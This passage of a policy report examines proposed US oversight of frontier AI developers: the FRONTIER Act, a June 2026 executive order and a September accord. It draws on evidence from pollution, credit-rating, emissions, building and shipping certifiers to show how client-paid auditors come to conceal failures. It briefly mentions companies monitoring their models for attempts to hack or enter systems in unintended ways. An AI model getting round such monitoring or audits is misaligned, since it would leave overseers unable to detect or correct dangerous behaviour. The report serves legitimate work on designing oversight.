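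If the IVO learned that a model had become more capable and that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days rather than wait six months. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, see whether the company had fixed its problems, or examine a new risk. This would give the government some of an examiner's freedom to follow up on anything unexpected, although it would still depend on a private organisation to do the work.

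The procedure is much weaker when a company disagrees with the IVO's recommendations. The bill punishes a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing a reporting deadline, but not directly for rejecting its recommendations. The invented company could answer every letter on time, keep its multiple-choice test and release the model. The Under Secretary might prevent this by requiring practical laboratory tests in every framework, or by using a power in the bill to set rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so much would depend on how ambitious those rules were.

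An IVO would have strong reasons to record its doubts. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if it seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. These rules might encourage IVOs to list many minor faults to protect themselves, but that would be better than leaving doubts unrecorded.

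A lawsuit would be a much smaller threat. If a model caused a catastrophe, people who had lost property could not sue the IVO. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those killed, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might attract organisations that could not afford to pay for a catastrophe, and it would make the licence the main incentive for IVOs to be careful.

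### Emergency orders

Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

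These orders could last much longer without a judge's approval than the 72 hours ARI proposed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A wrongly accused developer might therefore lose six weeks of sales.

In return, developers would gain some protection from ad hoc federal intervention. Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would respond to ARI's complaint that the administration already blocks releases using unspecified criteria. An official who gave another reason, such as trade policy, might still be able to restrict a model under other laws.

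### How the June draft differed

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, would have required every developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would have checked compliance and adequacy together, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The later FRONTIER Act reserves adequacy assessments for the largest companies. A developer with revenue of $1 billion a year, for example, would have needed one under the draft but not under the FRONTIER Act, because its $3 billion in revenue over 36 months would be too low.

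The draft would have had CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, license the IVOs. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable budget or pay provision for the Under Secretary it creates, and it funds only the registration of developers, through fees.

The draft would also have protected AI workers who reported violations of federal AI law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have won reinstatement and double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no such section, though some failures are hard to find without a tip from inside. But the draft did not authorize emergency orders, so a government that received an alarming audit would have had to rely on fines and court injunctions.

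They also treat state laws differently. The draft would have overridden any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower and has no end date. It covers rules on developers' transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and the IVOs' findings, and could sue to enforce the federal rules.

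### The arguments over the bill and its prospects

Supporters value the bill's flexibility. King calls it the most promising proposal to date because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and has IVOs assess each very large developer's framework instead. The threat of losing their licences would push IVOs to keep their tests up to date. A single federal system would also spare developers from following several similar state laws.

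Under ARI's plan, by contrast, only government staff would judge adequacy. Khan's objection to OpenAI's blueprint, that the network of private assessors does not yet exist, also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The Act partly allows for this by delaying the adequacy assessments until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. But an Under Secretary who never licensed one could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

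The override of state laws raises a similar timing problem. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that Washington should lead on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. The FRONTIER Act, as drafted, does not meet that test, because the override would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. In the meantime, California's framework requirements could lapse with nothing in force to replace them. Congress could close this gap by making the override start only when the federal duties do.

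Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. At the end of September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse over AI and President Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

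### The June executive order

Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier signing less than two weeks before because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government early access to their most advanced models so that officials can look for national security risks. The order does not let officials approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

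The draft order that Trump rejected in May gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. According to BGR, this period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If those partners then have the model for some time before its release, the government could see it well over 30 days before the public does.

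The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and two others among the agencies given 60 days to carry out instructions. The framework for reviewing models was not public, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it and develop it openly. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the public cannot judge whether the reviews are useful without knowing which models qualify, what officials look for or what happens after a worrying result.

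Testers under the order would also have no right to ask why managers at the hypothetical company saw one test result instead of three. They would arrive too late to do anything about the months when employees used the model without safeguards.

### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September deals more directly with how they manage risk. It commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives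 the reports and ensures that problems are fixed.

The companies set dates for these promises at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. According to Stan, the companies are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That could be useful if a company asked its auditor to criticise the drafts, though an auditor that helped write the standards would later be checking its own work.

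The phrase "operating as intended" suggests a compliance audit. If the invented company intended its multiple-choice test to measure recall, an auditor could truthfully report that the test worked. A stricter reading is possible, because a company presumably intends its controls to prevent disasters, but the accord does not require the auditor to use that reading.

Most of the details that decide how much an audit is worth are missing:

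- The accord does not define independence, so it does not rule out an auditor that sells the company other services.
- It sets no qualifications for auditors and no standard for them to follow.
- It gives them no stated right to see internal records, question staff or examine models that the company uses only internally.
- "Auditor or evaluator" could cover a firm that only tests models.
- The findings go to the board committee, with no requirement to send them to the government or publish them.
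- No deadline exists for finishing the first audit, and nothing says how often to repeat it.

A company that broke its promises would face no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies already take some of the measures in some form or had promised them before. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the companies' recent hacking incidents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was only a start.

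The contracts that the companies sign this month could settle some of the open questions. A company that wanted a serious audit could promise its auditor full access, let it interview anyone and agree to publish the findings. But a company could also meet the deadline and fully keep its word by hiring a firm for a few weeks to check a short list of controls.

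## Whether auditors paid by the audited company tell the truth

Under both the September accord and the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds a serious failure will know that reporting it could mean losing the next contract.

If only money mattered, an auditor would report bad news only when the expected penalty for hiding it was greater than the expected loss of future fees:

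p × S > q × V

Here p is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and S is what the auditor would then lose. The variable q is how much a bad report raises the chance that the client leaves, and V is the profit the auditor would have earned if the client had stayed.

A hypothetical auditor has three AI developers as clients and expects $3 million in future profit from each. It discovers a serious failure at one of them. Reporting the failure would make that client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, an expected loss of $1.5 million. If the auditor hid the failure and someone found out, it would pay a $1 million fine and lose its licence, along with the $9 million it expected from its three clients. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $1 million, so hiding the failure is more profitable than reporting it unless the chance of discovery rises above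 15 per cent.

An auditor with 100 such clients would put $301 million at risk by hiding one failure, so honesty would be more profitable even if the chance of discovery were only 1 per cent. An auditor with a single client would risk only $4 million, so the chance of discovery would have to be above 37.5 per cent for honesty to be more profitable. Client-paid auditing is therefore likely to work worse in a small market, even if the auditors there are no greedier than elsewhere.

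Some auditors would report the failure out of conscience, even against their own interests. Others may come to share a client's view without noticing, and a penalty for deliberate concealment won't deter them. The inequality also applies only if the auditor has already found the failure. Not looking is cheaper and safer, since an auditor who never asks for the test logs can't be penalized for concealing what they show.

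### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the pollution regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors.

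Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

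The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
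- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

The old system produced largely false information. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges took the same measurement, 59 per cent of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

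False reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common under the reformed system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and reformed systems, and firms that did so reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

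The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution in the reformed group was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

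Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for readings many times over the limit. Plants that were slightly over had little to fear from an honest report and did little to reduce their pollution. Similarly, an honest audit of an AI developer may change its behaviour only if someone is likely to act on the findings. The September accord has no penalties, and those in Illinois are small.

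### Which parts of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They added the accuracy bonus a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that it had its own effect. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors got the bonus and something else could have changed at the same time.

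Duflo and her co-authors expect the parts to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would win business whoever paid the fee. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it. In the inequality, random assignment brings q close to zero and repeat measurements raise p.

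This study therefore gives little support to a law that only moves payment to a central fund. It also gives little support to one that only makes companies change auditors every few years, because Gujarat already had such a rule when most of the false reporting took place.

The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

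### Bonds, cars and factories

Most studies of other industries also suggest that assessors favor the companies that pay them, although these studies lack random assignment. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

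Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that charged investors. Perhaps companies shared more information with an agency they had hired, but that would not easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's, both paid by issuers, later settled with the US government for inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

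Vehicle tests give a more direct measure of leniency, because someone else can test similar cars. California drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions inspections. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no penalty for failing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) summarises a 1998 study in which Hubbard used these tests to estimate that private inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. Dealership inspectors were no more lenient than the state with newer cars, where a warranty covered the repairs and they had no need to save the customer money.

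Hubbard also estimated how much money a garage loses by failing cars. Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, a garage that failed one more car each month would lose about $47 a month in inspection profits. This is a real-world estimate of the right-hand side of the inequality. The amount is small, but it seems to have been enough to change how garages behaved.

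Competition between testing stations made the problem worse in New York. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, stations passed about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect per competitor is small, but it did not appear at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones. Bribes to individual inspectors seem to have been rare, so the stations' main motive was probably repeat business.

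Stricter standards do not solve this problem by themselves. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. A government that set tougher minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks might likewise get favourable audits rather than safer companies.

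Factory audits are closer to a review of risk governance, since they require interviews and judgement as well as measurements. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise their 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid rather than the buyer, when they had less training or experience, or when they had visited that supplier before. Some of these patterns could have innocent explanations. For example, a factory may have fixed its problems since the last visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run.

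Together, these studies make it unlikely that professional standards alone keep auditors honest when the audited company pays them. They do not show that AI auditors would mislead the public as often as the auditors in Gujarat did. The next section examines how similar pressures on private certifiers of buildings, ships and food have contributed to disasters.

### Reputation, liability and inspection

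Supporters of client-paid audits can reply that auditors also take a risk by lying, since those who are caught could lose other clients, face lawsuits or be punished by a public inspector. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and her co-authors found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think that reputation should do more to keep auditors honest in a concentrated market, but note that in recent American history it has not been enough without public oversight.

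Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, is the best-known example. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had a valuable reputation to protect, but it also had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. It was also, in effect, auditing some arrangements it had helped design.

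Liability has a similar weakness, because victims can't sue until they learn of an auditor's failure, which is usually after the damage is done. The rating agencies' settlements came years after the crisis. The FRONTIER Act would also block some claims against IVOs, which would reduce S further.

There is better evidence for inspecting auditors, mostly from the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of public companies. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised more of an auditor's work on internal controls, the auditor issued more adverse opinions, which report serious weaknesses in a company's procedures for preventing errors and fraud. This is the most relevant finding for AI, because an audit of risk governance is largely an audit of internal controls.

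Some foreign governments bar the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* reports that US-listed foreign companies received higher-quality audits where the PCAOB could inspect the auditor. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

Investors also seem to trust audited accounts more once inspections begin. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, uses the fact that public oversight reached companies at different times to compare market reactions before and after it started. Investors responded more strongly to earnings news afterwards. This measures their confidence in the accounts rather than the accounts' accuracy, though investors have good reason to judge carefully because their money is at stake. Two of the three researchers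 had roles at the PCAOB, according to Leuz's 2015 summary, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*.

Inspections therefore probably improve client-paid audits, but not always enough. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of emissions stations in 2010. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues still found that stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Only a small share of stations lost their licences that year, even temporarily, so an owner could reason that the risk was low.

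### Why AI auditors are exposed

An AI auditor could earn most of its income from two or three developers, so it would have few other clients to lose if its dishonesty were discovered. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models. This may discourage evaluators, even non-profits that charge no fee, from publishing embarrassing findings. In the inequality, V should therefore include the value of continued access, which for a research organisation might be greater than the fee.

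A dishonest auditor is also unlikely to be caught. Developers usually negotiate contracts with evaluators case by case and keep the terms confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming who did them. An anonymous assessor can hardly gain or lose a public reputation. In the invented example of the company that left a virus test score of 83 out of its summary, an auditor who ignored the omission would probably be exposed only if an employee spoke up.

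Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an audit's results removes the most direct financial pressure on auditors, but they will still want the company to hire them again next year. Illinois also has no public inspector, which makes a dishonest audit less likely to be discovered. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that hid a failure could lose its licence, but compliance auditors would not be licensed.

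More competition could make audits less reliable, although the field needs more people and advocates of a market for AI auditors want many firms to enter it. If New York's experience is a guide, each new firm gives a developer another chance to find a lenient auditor. Newcomers, which nearly all AI auditors will be, may be the most lenient because they are trying to win their first clients.

There are also reasons to expect AI auditors to behave better than Gujarat's. Most current AI auditors are specialist non-profits, partly funded by philanthropy, and many of their staff joined because they worry about AI. A developer may also want a critical report that helps it avoid a disaster. These motives could weaken as the law creates a larger commercial market, and a developer that wanted an easy audit would have no reason to pick the most committed organisation.

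### Who else could pay, and who should choose

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the developer. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, but recommend no single model because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. The table gives the main options with the likely advantages and problems of each.

| Who would pay the auditor | Why the auditor might be more honest | What could still go wrong |
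|---|---|---|
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | It has little reason to care about harm beyond the policy's limit, and may want to keep the developer as a customer |
| A fund run by a regulator | The auditor needs the regulator's approval rather than the developer's | Officials could favour auditors who tell them what they want to hear |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work | They want a product that works safely | They may care little about models used only inside the developer, or about harm to strangers |
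| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | An industry body that spent it could prefer lenient auditors |

A government could also combine these funding sources. For example, insurers could pay for routine audits and a public fund could pay for repeat checks. A later section compares levies with other ways of funding oversight.

Changing who pays for an audit can replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that when investors pay for ratings, analysts may favour those investors' existing positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot an unreliable rating. An insurer or corporate customer that paid for an AI audit would also have its own interests, and the public would have trouble spotting a poor audit.

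The Gujarat experiment suggests that lawmakers should worry at least as much about who chooses the auditor as about who pays. A developer could still pay for the audit if a regulator assigned the auditor, set the fee and had someone check the work. British financial regulators already use part of this approach when they appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense.

For AI, a regulator might assign each developer a licensed auditor by lottery. An assignment would probably need to last several years, because learning how a frontier developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex cases. Rules would also need to bar the auditor from selling the developer other services, or it could still profit from pleasing its client. If there were only two or three qualified auditors, though, a lottery would change little, and the regulator might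 have to assign a developer an auditor with the wrong expertise.

Repeat checks would also need adapting. Gujarat's colleges repeated a fifth of readings across hundreds of plants. With five developers, a fifth of the audits would be only one a year, so it would be better for a regulator to repeat part of every audit. The colleges were also suitable because they never competed to audit the same plants. Rival AI auditors might be lenient with one another or exaggerate each other's mistakes, so government testers such as CAISI's would be better.

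These checks would suit a compliance audit better than an adequacy assessment. A second team could read the invented company's logs and show that a run was missing, much as the colleges showed that a reading was false. But two teams could honestly disagree about whether a multiple-choice test was good enough, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team might simply reward conventional opinions.

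A second team would also need records that nobody had altered since the first audit. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Auditors would take a greater risk by lying if the developer kept every test log, no matter who chose or paid them.

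## What happened where private certifiers took over from government inspectors

The studies of pollution audits and emissions tests measured how payment affects an assessor's everyday judgements, but they are less informative about rare disasters. Builders, shipowners, food companies and hospitals also choose and pay private certifiers, in some cases for work that government inspectors once did. Some buildings, ships and food that these certifiers approved later killed people or caused enormous damage. In several of these cases, government inspectors had missed the same dangers.

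### Building control in England

Building control means checking that construction work meets legal minimum standards, such as those for fire safety. The Building Act 1984 let private firms compete with English councils for this work, and the developer chooses and pays the inspector. Only one private body took part until 1997, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), a group of experts that advised the government. Others then joined, and many developers preferred them for their speed and flexibility. Close to 250 council departments and about 80 private firms now do this work in England.

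The panel heard concerns that pressure from clients, rather than risk, often determined how many times an inspector visited. Inspectors saw some house extensions only once, at completion, and missed structural defects. This was partly because, in 2012 and 2013, the government removed several requirements for builders to notify the council at key stages of construction.

Private inspectors also have little power over a builder who ignores them. Only councils can issue formal notices to stop or correct work, so a private firm that wants enforcement must hand the project back to the council and lose the client. The panel heard that some firms delay handing projects back to protect their relationship with the client. Councils often lack the staff and legal support to act on the cases they receive, and formal enforcement is rare.

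The worst failure of English building control happened under local government inspectors, not private ones. A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, after a refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. The building control body was the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, which also owned the tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's 2024 final report found that the council's inspectors had failed to ensure the design complied with the regulations and that their department bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition.

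The Inquiry nevertheless thought commercial competition had damaged public inspectors as well as private ones. Councils had to win work from the developers they were supposed to police, and many in the industry had come to regard building control as a source of advice. Government inspectors still have a conflict of interest if their department needs the client's fee.

Private certifiers did contribute to the Grenfell disaster at an earlier stage. The British Board of Agrément, which manufacturers pay to certify construction products, had issued a reassuring certificate for the cladding panels. Arconic, the manufacturer, had fire tests showing that the panels performed much worse when folded into the shape later used on the tower, but withheld the results from the certifier. An AI auditor who read only the invented company's summary, with its virus test score of 78, would be in the same position.

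### How England changed its system

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended developers' choice of inspector for higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, now controls that work. It has also had difficulties, and the UK government's *Progress report* (2026) describes operational and policy changes, under new interim leaders, to speed up its decisions.

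Developers can still choose their inspector on most other projects. The panel, chaired by the engineer Judith Hackitt, called this "incompatible with impartial decision-making". It wants fewer, larger public bodies to assign inspectors according to competence, capacity and risk. Private firms could still carry out inspections, but the public body would issue the completion certificate. During the transition, developers could state a preference, and private inspectors would gain the power to issue stop notices.

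This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned auditors to plants, than to nationalisation. The panel thought England needed to keep private firms' experience, especially as the country was already about 2,000 inspectors short. In its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the UK government accepts the diagnosis but promises further analysis and consultation before deciding on the remedies.

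The government took a different approach to construction products. The Inquiry had recommended that a new construction regulator certify them itself. Ministers replied that issuing certificates would give the regulator its own conflict of interest, and proposed licensing the private certifiers instead. They also proposed letting the regulator demand any information it considers necessary about a product's tests. That power would address the Arconic problem more directly than changing who issues the certificates.

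### Private surveyors in Australia

Australia moved further towards private inspection. A 1991 model law let builders and owners hire a private building surveyor to approve a design, inspect the work and certify that people could move in. *Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir 2018), a review for the country's building ministers, found that private surveyors by then handled the vast majority of approvals in every state and territory. Even when the owner formally appointed the surveyor, the builder or designer usually influenced the choice.

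Governments did little to check the surveyors' work. Most regulators told Shergold and Weir that they had never audited surveyors proactively or had begun only in the previous three or four years. Those audits mostly concerned paperwork. Only two jurisdictions had cancelled any surveyors' registrations, and they had cancelled few. Councils had meanwhile lost much of their capacity to inspect buildings, but states still expected them to deal with the results of poor private work.

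Some private surveyors also complained to the review that when they reported an uncooperative builder, the authorities ignored them or began investigating the surveyor instead. A private reviewer has less reason to report problems if nobody will act on them.

In November 2014, fire spread up 13 storeys of the Lacrosse apartment building in Melbourne within minutes through combustible cladding. More than 400 people escaped. A tribunal held the private surveyor's firm responsible for about a third of the damages, but not until 2019, about seven years after the building was finished. Most of the rest fell on the fire engineer and the architects.

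Shergold and Weir recommended legal limits on conflicts of interest, a code of conduct, a duty to report builders who broke the rules and more government audits. Some states were considering a "cab-rank" system, in which officials would assign surveyors to projects. The review did not recommend abolishing private certification, but this is weak evidence in its favour. In their *Submission to Inquiry into the regulation of building standards* (2019), Weir and Shergold explain that they had not considered alternatives, because their recommendations had to suit states with different systems.

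By July 2019, New South Wales had not fully met any of the recommendations that required new laws. Serious defects had by then forced residents out of two apartment towers in Sydney. The state kept private certifiers, but in 2020 it gave officials the power to inspect apartment blocks during construction and block the certificate that residents need before moving in. The Australian Capital Territory had fully implemented 11 of the 24 recommendations by 2025, according to the ACT Government's *National building confidence report*.

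### Ships and the societies that certify them

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which must make sure the ship is safe. Most flag states delegate much of this work to classification societies, private organisations such as Lloyd's Register that survey ships and issue certificates. The shipowner chooses and pays a society that the flag state recognises.

Two oil spills damaged confidence in this arrangement. The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship after its owner moved it from another society the year before. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, which the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had certified, sank off Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes. French courts convicted RINA over the *Erika*. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost because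 it could not show that the society had been reckless.

The EU responded by tightening its control over the societies. A 2009 regulation requires the European Commission to assess each society it recognises at least every two years. The Commission can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the relevant work, or withdraw its recognition. When an owner changes societies, the old one must hand over the ship's full history, and the new one cannot issue certificates until all overdue surveys are complete.

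Legislators could easily copy that last rule for AI auditors, which would make it harder for a developer to escape a critical auditor by hiring another. A second EU rule bars a society from depending substantially on a single business for its income. That rule would be harder to apply to AI auditors because they have so few clients.

### Port inspections as a check on certificates

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), maritime authorities in Europe and Canada also inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, whatever certificates the ships carry. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

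If a ship has a serious fault that its classification society should have prevented, the inspector records the society as responsible. The table shows the number of detentions attributed in this way to selected societies from 2023 to 2025. The counts and ratings come from Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026), and the last column divides detentions by inspections.

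| Society | Rating | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Detentions per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | High | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08 |
| DNV | High | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14 |
| Lloyd's Register | High | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21 |
| RINA | High | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36 |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | High | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47 |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | Medium | 539 | 14 | 2.6 |
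| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | Low | 273 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | Low | 106 | 6 | 5.7 |

The rate for Hellas was about 70 times the rate for ABS, though the Hellas rate is based on only six detentions. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris agreement, also finds weak certifiers. Its *Performance of Recognized Organization* gives its lowest rating to Cosmos Marine Bureau, which had 17 detentions in 452 inspections between 2022 and 2024.

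Some of these differences reflect the ships rather than the surveyors. Owners of old, badly maintained vessels may look for a lenient classification society, and port inspectors visit riskier ships more often. But the large societies examine thousands of ships whose owners pay them, and port inspectors rarely blame them for a serious fault. Certificates can therefore have value even when the shipowner pays for them.

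One likely reason is that a society's rating affects its customers. The authorities use the rating to calculate each ship's risk profile, which helps determine how often they inspect the ship. An owner who chooses a poorly rated society can expect more inspections, which can cause expensive delays in port. Owners therefore have a reason to want a society with a good record, unlike customers of a vehicle testing station.

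At present, an inspector decides whether a society was responsible for a fault. From July 2027, a serious fault will count against whichever society issued the relevant certificate, according to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. A society will get a low rating if its detention rate is at least twice the overall average. The new method leaves less to the inspector's judgement, but it may penalise a society for damage that happened after a sound survey.

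Port inspections have not solved every problem. The Paris authorities report that the quality of certain societies has measurably declined, and detention rates remain well above pre-pandemic levels. They also worry about ships with fraudulent certificates and about substandard ships that pass along the coast without entering a port. Government testers who examine AI models only before release similarly miss models that companies use internally.

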